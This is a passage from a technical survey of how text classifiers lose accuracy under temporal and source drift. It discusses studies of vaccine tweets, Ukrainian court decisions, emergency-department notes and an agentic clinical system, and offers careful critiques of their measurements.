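### Small fine-tuned models and large prompted ones

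A team can also describe the task to a large general model instead of training a classifier on its own data. Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches. The table shows the accuracy of a T5 model with fewer than a billion weights, fine-tuned on a training dataset, and of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, given a few labelled examples from the same dataset in its prompt.

| Task and test data | Fine-tuned T5 | Prompted GPT-3.5 |
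|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: Amazon reviews (training source) | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Sentiment: sentences chosen to be difficult | 47.4% | 77.2% |
| Sentiment: tweets | 49.9% | 65.3% |
| Sentiment: sentences from film reviews | 75.2% | 75.1% |
| Inference: MNLI (training source) | 89.4% | 68.1% |
| Inference: pairs written to fool a model | 36.2% | 49.5% |
| Inference: contracts | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| Inference: pairs written by GPT-3 | 63.3% | 49.5% |

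The fine-tuned model did better on data from its training source in both tasks, but the prompted model did better on four of the six other datasets. On the last dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 26 points lower than on MNLI but still 14 points higher than the prompted model.

The comparison favours the prompted model. People built the difficult sentiment sentences and the second inference set partly by looking for examples that existing classifiers got wrong, and those classifiers were probably more like T5 than GPT-3.5. The prompted model's pretraining data may also have included some of the public test data. Yuan and colleagues note that only a test set published after such a model's training ended is certain to be a shift for it.

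Prompting does not always outperform fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B, a smaller general model, scored 42.7% on the tweets and 59.1% on the film sentences when prompted with examples, below the fine-tuned T5 on both. The benefit in the table came from particular large models, and both models in the table date from before 2025.

In the most recent comparison of costs, Valdes Gonzalez instead recommends fine-tuned encoders as the default for production tasks with fixed labels, and large prompted models where the categories change quickly. The accuracy figures behind that advice correspond to the Amazon and MNLI rows of the table, where the fine-tuned model also did better. They are a poor guide to performance on a channel that the training texts don't cover. In the 2026 hate-speech tests by Girón and colleagues, larger models usually lost less performance than BERT when moved between datasets, but the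 team had fine-tuned them, so the results don't show how much prompting would have helped.

### Architectures on later data

In *Drift Happens*, the newest broad comparison of model designs, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) created the shift by dividing 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 into half-year periods. They trained each model on all the reviews up to a cut-off date, then tested it on held-out reviews from the last training period and on reviews from all later periods. They repeated this for every cut-off date and for three seeds, and averaged the results.

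The task was to predict a review's star rating. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and true ratings, averaged within each star level and then across the levels. The table shows five of the 19 models. The first three take embeddings of individual words from a frozen RoBERTa model as input. The last two are frozen encoders with a small trained layer on top.

| Model | Error, same period | Error, later periods | Increase |
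|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Average of the embeddings, ignoring word order | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| ModernBERT | 1.022 | 1.086 | 0.064 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that models which fit the training period most closely tend to degrade fastest, and that developers should not choose a model by in-distribution accuracy alone. The increases in error support the first point. But the recurrent network, which had the largest increase of all 19 models, still made smaller errors on later reviews than DeBERTa-v3, which had the smallest increase. A program that gave every review three stars would be useless, but its error would stay at exactly 2 in every period with reviews at all five levels.

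The ranking reversed for models trained only on the first half of 2014. On later reviews, the recurrent networks had an average error of 1.101, compared with 0.993 for the models that average embeddings. With training data up to the first half of 2017, the recurrent networks had the lower error again, at 0.794 to 0.817. The earliest models had the least training data and were also tested over the longest period after training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A team with a small dataset and no plans to retrain is in a similar position, so it has some reason to include a simpler model among its candidates.

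The second text task was to assign papers on the preprint server arXiv to seven subject categories, with data from 2000 to 2025. Most models lost about 3 points of AUC on later years, whatever their design, but two encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost 6.5 and 7.3 points. These two also had the lowest in-distribution scores. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on Amazon reviews, so a model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another.

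In a third task, which used school portraits from 1905 to 2013, convolutional networks lost about 14 points of accuracy and a very simple network lost 7. But the largest convolutional network was still the most accurate on later years, at 79% compared with 62% for the simple network.

All the text models used a frozen encoder, whereas many deployed classifiers also fine-tune the encoder. The designs also differed in size, and Holzinger and Colletti ran no significance tests, so small differences between individual models mean little.

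### Classifiers that model the whole text

The classifiers described so far are discriminative, meaning they learn p(y|x), the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of a text given a label. Li, Kumar and Pathak expected generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts. Once a discriminative model can use a shortcut to label most training texts correctly, those texts hardly change its weights. A generative model keeps learning from all the texts because it has to predict every word.

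For text, the classifier is a language model trained on examples that each start with a marker for the correct class, and it learns to predict the words that follow. To classify a new comment, the model is run once for each class. The predicted class is the one under which the comment is most probable, taking into account how common each class is.

They tested the method on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity in this collection, so the researchers also reported accuracy on the worst-scoring subgroup of comments. They chose settings using only in-distribution accuracy, just as a developer would have to do without knowing how the data will shift.

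| Training method | All comments | Worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Discriminative, classes balanced | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier was 8 points more accurate on the worst subgroup but 11 points less accurate overall. It would be the better choice only if that subgroup made up more than about 57% of the traffic, assuming that the worst subgroup is the same for both methods and that accuracy on the remaining traffic stays at the overall figure. Balancing the classes achieved over half of the subgroup gain and lowered overall accuracy by half a point.

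These models had different architectures, but when Li and colleagues trained the same architecture with generative and discriminative objectives, the discriminative version scored 91.4% overall and 35.7% on the worst subgroup, so the training objective does make a difference. They trained every model from scratch to keep the comparison fair. Most small projects start from a pretrained model, and the experiment doesn't show whether the generative advantage would remain after pretraining. In their simulation, a generative classifier also did worse than logistic regression once the reliable feature became noisier.

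### Choosing between models with different seeds

Any comparison of models on shifted data has to allow for the spread between seeds. On the HANS pairs in which shared words are misleading and the second sentence isn't simply a part of the first, the scores of the 100 BERT models had a standard deviation of 12 points. If two models each vary this much, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 17 points with one run of each and 7.6 points with five. It takes about 11 runs of each to narrow the 95% interval to ±10 points. Many shifts are milder than HANS and would need fewer runs.

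Models can rank differently on accuracy on shifted texts, the drop from the held-out score, and the spread between seeds. Suppose the energy supplier trains two kinds of classifier with ten seeds each. Model A scores 94% on held-out web-form messages and averages 80% on app messages, with individual runs ranging from 70% to 88%. Model B scores 90% on web-form messages and averages 82% on app messages, with every run between 81% and 83%.

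Model A has the higher held-out score. Model B loses less accuracy on app messages and varies less between runs, but the most accurate single classifier for app messages is one of A's runs. The supplier needs labelled app messages to find it. With 300 of them, a score near 88% has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to separate A's good runs from its bad ones, although the selected run's score will slightly overstate its accuracy. If the supplier has no labelled app messages, it can't tell the 88% run from the 70% run, and B is the safer choice for the app.

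## Tests that train on the past and score on the future

To measure drift within a single source, developers use a chronological split. They sort labelled texts by date, train a classifier on the earlier ones and score it on the later ones. This matches the order in deployment, where every text that arrives is newer than the training texts.

If the energy supplier splits its April-to-June messages this way, it gets one score for one short gap between training and testing. With labels from several years, it could train on a twelve-month window, score the classifier on every later quarter, then slide the window forward by a quarter and repeat. The scores form a grid, with a row for each training window and a column for each test quarter.

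### What to compare the later score with

A score of 80% on later texts means little by itself. Most studies compare the score on later texts with the score from a random split of the same collection, or with the classifier's score on held-out texts from its training period. In both cases the two scores come from different test texts, so a lower score on the later texts may only mean that those texts are harder.

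A cleaner comparison keeps the test texts fixed and changes the training texts. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) trained two versions of each classifier on the same number of tweets. One version used only tweets from before the test period, while the other included some from the test period, but none of the tweets used for scoring. Nobody could deploy the second version, because it learns from texts written at the same time as the ones it labels, but the difference between the two scores estimates how much the time gap lowers accuracy.

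The date used to sort the examples also affects the test. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a collection of only finished trials. Sorting them by start date filled the latest part with short, small trials, because longer ones that began at the same time were still running. Sorting by completion date reduced the difference between the splits. The supplier would have the same problem if staff labelled each message only after closing the case, since the newest labelled messages would be the ones with quick solutions.

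### Three years of vaccine tweets

Müller and Salathé (2020) give the most detailed example with small training sets in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*. They collected English tweets about vaccination from July 2017 to October 2020 and had annotators label 11,893 of them by the writer's attitude to vaccines. Of these, 46% were positive, 36% neutral and 18% negative.

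They divided the labelled tweets into 13 bins of 90 days and drew 400 tweets for training and 150 for testing from each bin. They trained each classifier on four consecutive bins, or 1,600 tweets from 360 days, and scored it on the test tweets from the last of those bins and from every later bin. They repeated the procedure 50 times with new random draws, for both BERT and FastText, a much simpler classifier that averages learned word embeddings.

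The oldest FastText model started with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.42, and most later ones started near 0.50. These were weak classifiers, since guessing among the three classes would score about 0.32. The oldest model soon lost 5% to 10% of its starting F1. It recovered completely in autumn 2019, when some models scored 5% above their starting level. In early 2020, F1 dropped to about 20% below the start, which would be a fall from 0.50 to 0.40 for a model that began at 0.50. BERT scored higher throughout but lost a similar share.

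A team that had checked its model only in autumn 2019 would have concluded that performance hadn't declined. Performance fell unevenly over time, so an average yearly rate of decline would have been a poor guide to the change in any particular quarter.

Part of the drop in 2020 came from the test tweets becoming harder to classify. Even newly trained models started lower that year. People found the tweets harder too, and agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), fell to 0.36 by mid-2020 after rising from 0.37 to almost 0.45. But harder tweets can't explain why older models generally scored below newer ones on the same test tweets. The oldest model also had the lowest starting score, so part of this gap existed from the beginning.

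To look for a cause, Müller and Salathé converted the tweets to embeddings with a BERT model they had not trained on their data, then compared each period's average embedding. Tweets from February 2019 to February 2020 were relatively similar, while those from 2018 and mid-2020 differed more. This matches when the classifiers' performance held steady and when it declined. Negative and neutral tweets changed most, and F1 fell mainly for the negative class.

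With smaller training sets, Müller and Salathé report lower scores but the same drift patterns, though they describe the drift as barely visible with 400 training tweets. If a classifier starts only slightly above chance, its score has little room to fall, so a steady score over time isn't evidence of robustness.

The confidence bands around these curves are probably too narrow. Each bin had about 900 labelled tweets on average, so the 50 repeats drew mostly the same tweets. A test set of 150 contained only about 27 negative tweets.

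### A sentiment index that missed the decline

Researchers use classifiers like these to track public opinion, so Müller and Salathé also measured how the drift would affect a published trend. They ran two versions of the classifier on all the tweets from August 2018 onwards. They left one as it was in August 2018 and retrained the other every 90 days, each time replacing the oldest 400 training tweets with 400 new ones. For each version, they calculated a sentiment index by averaging the predictions each week, counting positive as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1.

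The index from the retrained FastText models began to fall in mid-2019 and fell further in 2020. The index from the frozen FastText model rose slightly until 2019 and then stayed flat, ending 0.3 points too high compared with the retrained one. The frozen BERT model captured the first drop in 2019 but then also diverged, though by less.

Errors in one class don't cancel out in an average. If 40% of tweets are positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative, the index is 0.10. If a classifier labels half of the negative tweets as positive, the index rises to 0.40. The retrained models are also an imperfect standard because their own scores were mediocre. Müller and Salathé ask for further studies to confirm the trend.

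They also mention an earlier study of Italian vaccine tweets that found no substantial gain from retraining. The study covered only September 2016 to January 2017 and retrained on 60 new tweets, so the period may have been too short or the sample too small to show an effect.

### Random and chronological splits of the same tweets

In *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection Towards COVID-19 Vaccination*, Mu, Jin and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of split on five published datasets. For the chronological split, they trained on the earliest 70% of the tweets, validated on the next 10% and tested on the latest 20%. The table gives macro-averaged F1. Its results for the English datasets come from a BERT model pretrained on COVID-19 tweets, and those for the other datasets come from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT.

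| Tweets | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| English, November to December 2020 | 0.853 | 0.745 |
| English, January 2020 to March 2021 | 0.693 | 0.676 |
| English, November 2020 to April 2022 | 0.672 | 0.677 |
| English, French and German, January 2020 to March 2021 | 0.645 | 0.620 |
| Several European languages, November 2020 to June 2021 | 0.442 | 0.437 |

The dataset covering the shortest period showed the largest loss, and the one covering the longest showed none. The shortest period began with the first announcements of a working vaccine, when topics came and went within days.

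Part of that loss probably comes from a change in the class mix. Accuracy on the same dataset fell by 4.6 points, from 85.0% to 80.4%, while F1 fell by almost 11. The two measures were nearly equal on the random split, as expected with classes of similar size. On the latest tweets, accuracy was 6 points higher than F1, which suggests that one class had become much more common than another.

Duplicates can also add to the difference between random and chronological scores by inflating the score on a random split. Mu and colleagues found tweets in the random test sets that were identical or nearly identical to training tweets. People copy and repost messages within hours or days, so a chronological split puts most copies in the same set.

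Two studies changed only the training texts and still found losses. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) reports that, on three collections of crisis tweets, BERT's F1 was 4.1 to 6.5 points lower with the older training tweets. Ushio and Camacho-Collados fine-tuned ten encoders on 2,300 to 5,000 tweets per classification task. The time gap lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points for hate speech and 0.8 for topics. Sentiment scores did not fall, although the training tweets dated from 2014 to 2016 and the test tweets from 2018.

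The hate-speech figure needs care because it comes from the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and two people wrote most of the hateful ones. All the test tweets date from eleven days in March 2015. Only the version trained with recent tweets correctly classified some of them, including insults aimed at contestants on a television cooking show. That version had seen other tweets from the same days, probably about the same contestants and by some of the same people. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados matched the class mix of the two training sets, the relative difference in accuracy fell from 5.2% to 3.1%. They matched it by discarding tweets from the training set with recent data, so its smaller size may account for part of the drop.

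Another possible flaw in these tests is that a recent encoder may have been pretrained on text from the test period, which can't happen in real use. Ushio and Camacho-Collados compared encoders pretrained with and without text from that period, and found that this made no clear difference to the size of the drop in performance. This suggests the flaw is minor. It also means a team can't rely on a newer encoder to make up for old labels.

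### Ukrainian court decisions in peace and war

*Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a much larger shift. The study covers 428,000 decisions by Ukrainian civil and commercial courts. The classifier predicts from the facts of a case whether the court granted the claim in full, in part or not at all. Ovcharov divided the decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021) and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). The table gives the macro-averaged F1 of XLM-RoBERTa Base, in percent.

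| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

The model trained on pre-war decisions scored 20.3 points lower on decisions from the latest period than on those from its own. The larger version of XLM-RoBERTa dropped 27.2 points. Two versions pretrained on legal text dropped only 11.2 and 12.2 points, but they scored much lower to begin with and were no better on the latest decisions.

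The last column gives a fairer estimate of how much old training data lowered the score. A model trained on decisions from 2022–2026 scored only 60.3 on that period, so about 7 of the 20.3 points lost reflect harder cases. The other 13.4 points are the difference in score between training on old and recent data, measured on the same test decisions.

In the other direction, the model trained on the latest decisions did slightly better on pre-war cases than the pre-war model did. Ovcharov's explanation is that new laws introduce concepts such as martial law while most older concepts remain in use, so recent decisions contain both.

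These figures are approximate, because the paper reports the scores within each period twice, with differences of up to about 3 points. A simple classifier based on word counts beat every neural model, scoring 86.5 on pre-war decisions. Ovcharov attributes this partly to phrases in the full text that state the outcome, which the neural models miss because they read only the first 512 tokens. If so, the simple classifier's high score is weak evidence that it can predict judgments from facts.

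Ovcharov then tested sequential retraining, in which a model trains on the oldest period first, then the middle one and finally the latest. This raised the two general models' F1 on decisions from 2022–2026 by 16.5 and 19.0 points, to about 60 and 61. Both also improved on pre-war cases. Training in the reverse order lowered their F1 on the latest decisions by 14.3 and 12.2 points. These results come from a single run of each model.

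However, training on the latest period alone gave scores of about 60 and 59 on those decisions. The two earlier periods therefore added almost nothing for new cases and only 2 or 3 points for old ones. The 120,000 recent labels recovered the loss, and the experiment doesn't show how much a team could recover with a few hundred.

### Recent labels or more labels

When a team retrains a classifier, it has to decide how far back the training data should go. Müller and Salathé cite a study of hashtag prediction in which training on all past examples worked better than using a sliding window or combining models from different periods. In their own data, they spread 800 training tweets over 180, 270 or 360 days. Classifiers trained on the shorter windows sometimes scored slightly higher at first, then declined slightly faster in relative terms.

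Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that training on recent examples worked better when the number of labels was fixed. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to classify descriptions of software vulnerabilities by type of underlying weakness, using either examples from all earlier years or the same number from the latest year only. Training on the latest year gave higher average accuracy on the following year in all 20 combinations of year and training-set size, by 2.63 points on average.

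Keeping old labels enlarges the training set at no cost, so a team with few labels has reason to keep them unless the labelling rules have changed. When the team pays for new labels, the vulnerability results are a reason to spend the money on recent texts.

The same study tested how distance in time affects language models more generally. Thomas and colleagues pretrained separate models on single years of web text, from three large collections that start in 2013. For a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t*, they calculated the excess loss

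Δ*L*(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*),

where *L* measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year itself removes the effect of years that are harder to predict. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test, and was larger when the test year came later than when it came earlier. This is evidence that written language drifts steadily in one direction. It doesn't follow that a classifier's error rises just as smoothly, because many changes in wording have no bearing on the label.

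Thomas and colleagues also asked how quickly a test score becomes outdated. They ran 19 model configurations, without further training, on 12 datasets with dates, including patents, medical abstracts and court citations. They then predicted each model's score in the next year or month from its earlier scores. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

| Prediction for the next period | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
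|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing, which gives recent scores more weight | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Pooling old results can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. On one dataset of arXiv titles, the same Llama model had the best average past score for all 11 target years, although a Qwen model did better in 10 of them.

With small samples, smoothing is safer than relying on the latest month alone because it averages out some of the noise. If the energy supplier tests 100 messages a month and the true accuracy is 90%, each monthly score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is larger than any difference in the table.

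### When the passage of time does little harm

Performance hardly fell on several tasks in these studies, seemingly because the vocabulary that the label depends on changed little. Sentiment classifiers remained reliable across a two-year gap because words such as "love" and "upset" keep their meaning. In *Twitter Topic Classification* (2022), a chronological split lowered F1 most for arts and culture, where names and titles change quickly, and not at all for business. Holzinger and Colletti found small losses for most models on arXiv subjects, which fits this pattern.

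In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) compared three tasks, using the same number of texts and the same class mix for every year. They trained classifiers on each year separately and tested them on all the others. Classifiers of book reviews, with data from 2000 to 2018, lost less performance than classifiers of tweets about gender equality or of general tweet sentiment. In the two sets of tweets, about 60% of the words in a year's vocabulary occurred in no other year. Far fewer words appeared or disappeared over time in the reviews.

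A team can count such words without labels to estimate the risk roughly, but the count doesn't measure the risk of concept shift.

A small loss on later texts can also mean that the classifier relies on a shortcut that still works. *Generalizing to the Future* (2022) describes fake-news detectors that tend to call any story about Donald Trump real, because most such stories in the training data were. That link depends on current news, so a chronological split can expose it. In ISOT, by contrast, the publishers' house styles stayed the same over the period, and Verma's date split barely reduced performance.

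The supplier's complaints classifier would pass in the same way if complaints came as letters and enquiries as web-form messages in both April and June. To expose the length rule, the supplier has to test on complaints and enquiries that arrived through the same channel.

### Changed language, class mix or labelling

As with a held-out source, a lower score on later texts doesn't show whether the language, the class mix or the labelling changed. The effects of these changes on the score can also offset each other. Suppose the share of urgent messages doubles from 10% to 20% in winter, and the supplier's classifier now misses 30% of them instead of 20%. If its false-positive rate stays the same, its F1 rises slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75, because precision is higher when urgent messages are more common.

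Alkhalifa and colleagues removed this effect by giving every period the same class mix. The resulting score no longer estimates performance on actual traffic, so a team needs to report scores with and without this adjustment.

Changes in labelling are harder to detect. Ovcharov used fixed text patterns to extract the outcomes of court cases and warns that the errors from this method could differ between periods. Alkhalifa and colleagues labelled one set of tweets using emojis, and people can start to use an emoji in a new way while the labelling rule stays the same. In the vaccine data, the fall in agreement between annotators might reflect more ambiguous tweets, less careful annotators, or both.

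The supplier could separate the effect of changing messages from the effect of changing labelling by having its current staff relabel a sample of the old test messages, mixed with new ones and without dates. If the classifier scores 94% on the old messages with their original labels and 88% with the new labels, the messages can't have caused the difference, because they are the same. About 6 points of a later fall in the score would then probably come from the labelling.

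## Observation of systems in use

A chronological split uses old data to simulate deployment. A more direct test is to leave a finished system unchanged, run it on texts that arrive later or come from somewhere new, and have people check its output. This also exposes the system to changes that no experimenter planned, such as new record-keeping software or a pandemic. Checking the output requires a lot of labelling. Most of the detailed examples come from medicine.

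### Ten years of emergency department notes

Rozova and colleagues developed their self-harm detector on triage notes that nurses at the Royal Melbourne Hospital wrote between 2012 and 2017. The system first cleans each note by expanding shorthand, splitting run-together words, correcting known misspellings and replacing slang names for drugs. It then represents the note by its words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that appear in few other notes. Decision trees convert 1,931 of these features into a probability of self-harm, and the system flags the note if that probability is above 0.32. Cleaning the notes raised the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) from 0.81 to 0.85 in cross-validation.

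The team then ran the unchanged system on notes from the next four years at the same hospital and on ten years of notes from Latrobe Regional Hospital, about 150 km outside Melbourne. Trained annotators had read every note, including those the system did not flag, so the team could calculate recall as well as precision.

| | Melbourne, 2012–2017 (test split) | Melbourne, 2018–2021 | Regional hospital, 2012–2021 |
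|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 79,823 | 329,655 | 316,877 |
| PR AUC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In Melbourne, the system's performance fell very little over four years. Recall dipped in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic reached Australia, and then stabilised. At the regional hospital, 29% of flags were wrong, compared with 21% on the test split. This drop in precision would not have been visible in the AUC, because nearly all the notes are easy to recognise as unrelated to self-harm.

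The class mix can't explain the loss either. Self-harm was slightly more common at the regional hospital, at 1.7% of notes against 1.4%. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, precision would have risen to about 0.82.

The system's main purpose is to estimate how many people come to hospital after harming themselves, and in that estimate false positives can offset missed cases. The number of flags divided by the number of true cases equals recall divided by precision. At the regional hospital this ratio is 0.73/0.71, so the ten-year total would be only about 3% too high.

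Quarterly precision at the regional hospital dropped from early 2017 until early 2019, which would have inflated the estimated number of self-harm cases. Recall declined from the second half of 2020 onwards, which would have lowered it. If recall fell from 0.73 to 0.60 and precision stayed at 0.71, the estimate would fall by 18% even if the true number of cases did not change. A health department could mistake this for a real decline in self-harm.

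### What differed in the regional notes

After cleaning, about 75% of the distinct words in the later Melbourne notes also occurred in the development notes. The proportion was about the same for the regional notes, so spelling was not the main problem.

The larger difference was in how often the system's chosen words and phrases occurred. Terms for medication and alcohol, such as "panadol", "mg" and "etoh" (alcohol), were among those that differed most. Rozova and colleagues conclude that self-harm at the regional hospital more often involved taking medication, and that self-poisoning may have been more common there than self-injury. They inferred this from word statistics and did not count the methods of self-harm. The regional notes were also longer, averaging 277 characters against 130, so the nurses there may simply have recorded doses more often.

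Individual errors show how much the system depends on exact wording. It gave a note of self-harm a probability of 0.0012 because the note contained "polupharmacy" and "agtiated", and its fixed dictionary had neither misspelling. It gave 0.0002 to another note, which described a patient who had "taken aloe pain killers", presumably meaning "a lot of". No usable threshold would catch notes with scores this low.

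### How much local labelling restored

Because the cleaning step worked about equally well at both hospitals, adjusting it was unlikely to recover much. Rozova and colleagues instead retrained the classifier on regional notes, starting with 2012 and adding a year at a time. PR AUC reached 0.85 only when they included all six years through 2017. A classifier trained on notes from both hospitals reached 0.81.

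These are cross-validation scores for notes from the training years. They show that local labels can produce a good classifier for the regional hospital, but they don't show that such a classifier would have avoided the fall in recall from 2020.

The team estimates that labelling six years of regional notes would take 6,320 person-hours. At its rate of 20 hours per 1,000 notes, however, that is enough time to label about 316,000 notes, which is the full ten years' worth. Six years of notes, at the hospital's average of about 31,700 a year, would take about 3,800 hours.

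Few teams with a small dataset could manage either amount. The original training set was also far larger than theirs would be, although only about 4,400 of its notes recorded self-harm. The stable results in Melbourne therefore don't show that a classifier trained on 5,000 notes would be as stable.

### A small training set in a changing service

The closest comparison for a classifier trained on a few hundred texts is a test of undeployed models. In *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* (Güneysu and Benk Ayaz, 2026), two psychiatrists at a Turkish university hospital used referral notes to predict what a child psychiatrist would decide after seeing the patient. They trained logistic regression models on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019, using the words of the note and the patient's age, sex and referring department. They applied the models unchanged to 209 patients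 from 2022 to 2025.

One psychiatrist took the correct labels from the written replies to the referrals, and a second relabelled 150 cases without seeing the first set of labels. Agreement was high in both periods, so a change in labelling is unlikely to explain the results. But the patients had changed a great deal, with the share referred by the anaesthesiology clinic rising from 0.4% to 17.7%.

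The models' performance varied by decision. For decisions about medication, average precision was 0.663 on the later patients, almost the same as the 0.662 from cross-validation on all 656 patients. For psychosocial support, AUC was 0.53 on the later patients (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.67), so the model may have been no better than guessing. Only about 22 of the later patients had received this support, too few for a precise estimate.

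For follow-up appointments, average precision fell from 0.721 to 0.586, mostly because follow-up was less common among the later patients. It was planned for 61% of all patients and 46% of the later ones, so random guessing would score about 0.61 and 0.46. The model therefore scored about 0.11 above random guessing in cross-validation and 0.13 above it on the later patients.

Güneysu and Benk Ayaz also compared the models with versions that didn't use the notes. Adding the notes changed average precision on the later patients by between −6 and +8 points, and none of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study had too few patients to show whether the notes helped.

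### A silent trial on 884 cancer notes

Some cancer drugs work by activating the immune system, which may then attack healthy organs. Clinicians often record these side effects only in free text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system to find six of them, including inflammation of the lungs (pneumonitis) and the heart (myocarditis), described in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. The system is agentic, meaning that it divides the task among several prompted copies of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. For detection and for grading severity, the model runs three times and another copy resolves any differences between the results.

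The team wrote the prompts using 26 notes and tested the system on 263 others. From May to July 2025 it ran a silent trial, in which the output did not affect patients' care, on 884 new notes in the same Boston health system. Reviewers labelled each note for current and past events of all six conditions, and recorded severity, cause and certainty.

The trial's headline F1 of 0.76 comes from reducing each of these labels to yes or no and then pooling them. For a fairer comparison, the retrospective column below averages the corresponding six scores for each condition.

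| Condition | Retrospective F1 | Silent trial F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroiditis | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Hepatitis | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Colitis | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Pneumonitis | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Myocarditis | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Dermatitis | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Overall | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the fall to distribution shift. The new notes came years after many of the test notes, used different templates, and covered a wider range of patients and writing styles. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not separate these changes from other possible causes.

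One possible explanation for the trial's lower F1 is the way it was calculated. The retrospective figures are macro-averages over "event present" and "event absent", and F1 for "event absent" is usually high when events are rare. The trial's figure is defined without this averaging. If the 0.76 is for "event present" alone, and F1 for "event absent" was 0.98, the comparable average would be 0.87, and more than half of the apparent fall would disappear.

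A change in the share of notes that record an event could have a similar effect. The trial's new notes included many kinds, such as radiology reports and discharge summaries, and side effects may have been rarer in them. For example, a classifier with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 has an F1 for "event present" of 0.95 if 40% of notes record the event, but 0.75 if 5% do.

The retrospective scores may also have been too high from the start. The team compared several models and designs on the 263 test notes and kept the best. It also tuned the prompts only for pneumonitis, the condition whose F1 later fell the most, by 23 points. That drop is consistent with prompts that fitted the early pneumonitis notes too closely, although one condition out of six is weak evidence.

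The labels are another source of uncertainty. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, but the assistant labelled the other 782 alone. The paper also mentions "override rates", which suggests reviewers may have seen the system's answers. If so, the answers could have influenced their labels and made the system look better than it was.

Nobody fitted this system's weights to labelled notes, so the trial can't show how much a small trained classifier would lose. It does show that a retrospective score can be an unreliable forecast even without such training. In the retrospective test, a list of 779 search terms detected events about as well as some of the language models. Running the same list on the 884 notes would help to show whether those notes were harder regardless of method.

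### Hungarian comments about vaccines

A system built by researchers at MILAB, Hungary's national AI laboratory, to monitor online discussion of COVID-19 vaccination is closer to the small classifiers in ordinary use. According to MILAB's *What's the shelf-life of a classification?*, the team labelled 10,000 comments by hand and trained a BERT model on them, finishing in spring 2021. New comments kept arriving, and by the end of the year the team was unsure whether the model still worked, so it labelled a second set of comments from autumn 2021.

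*Boosting Classification Reliability of NLP Transformer Models in the Long Run* (Kmetty, Kollányi and Boros, 2024) compared ways of updating a model, drawing on more than eight million comments from September 2020 to December 2021. Using all the available unlabelled comments worked best. This probably means that the model continued its pretraining on them and so learned the new vocabulary but no new labels.

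The unlabelled comments only slowed the decline. Kmetty and colleagues conclude that a team can't maintain performance in a fast-changing debate without regularly labelling new texts. Training on many unlabelled comments about a newly approved vaccine may teach a model which words accompany the vaccine's name, but the model can still lack examples of comments about it labelled as hostile or not.

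They also tried concentrating on comments with words that were not in the model's training data, and advise against it. Drawing comments at random from the new period was more efficient, possibly because comments with unfamiliar words are unusual in other ways, such as having more misspellings and names. Selecting for unfamiliar words also misses comments in which a familiar word has acquired a new meaning.

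Kmetty and colleagues summarise these findings as an order of preference, without scores, so they can't be used to calculate an expected error rate. The findings agree in direction with the vaccine-tweet simulation by Müller and Salathé, in which the performance of frozen classifiers also declined during the pandemic. Both studies concern one subject in an exceptional period, and the performance of a classifier for routine billing enquiries might change much less in the same time.

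### Whether calibration fails before ranking

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the texts it scores at 0.3 are positive. Calibration can fail even while the classifier still ranks texts well. In *Validation is not enough* (2026), Kopanitsa followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment to see whether calibration or ranking failed first.

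None of the four systems is a text classifier. Two predict deterioration and sepsis from hospital records, one supports diagnosis from laboratory results and other structured data, and one predicts outcomes from measurements from scans. Their models and thresholds did not change during the study.

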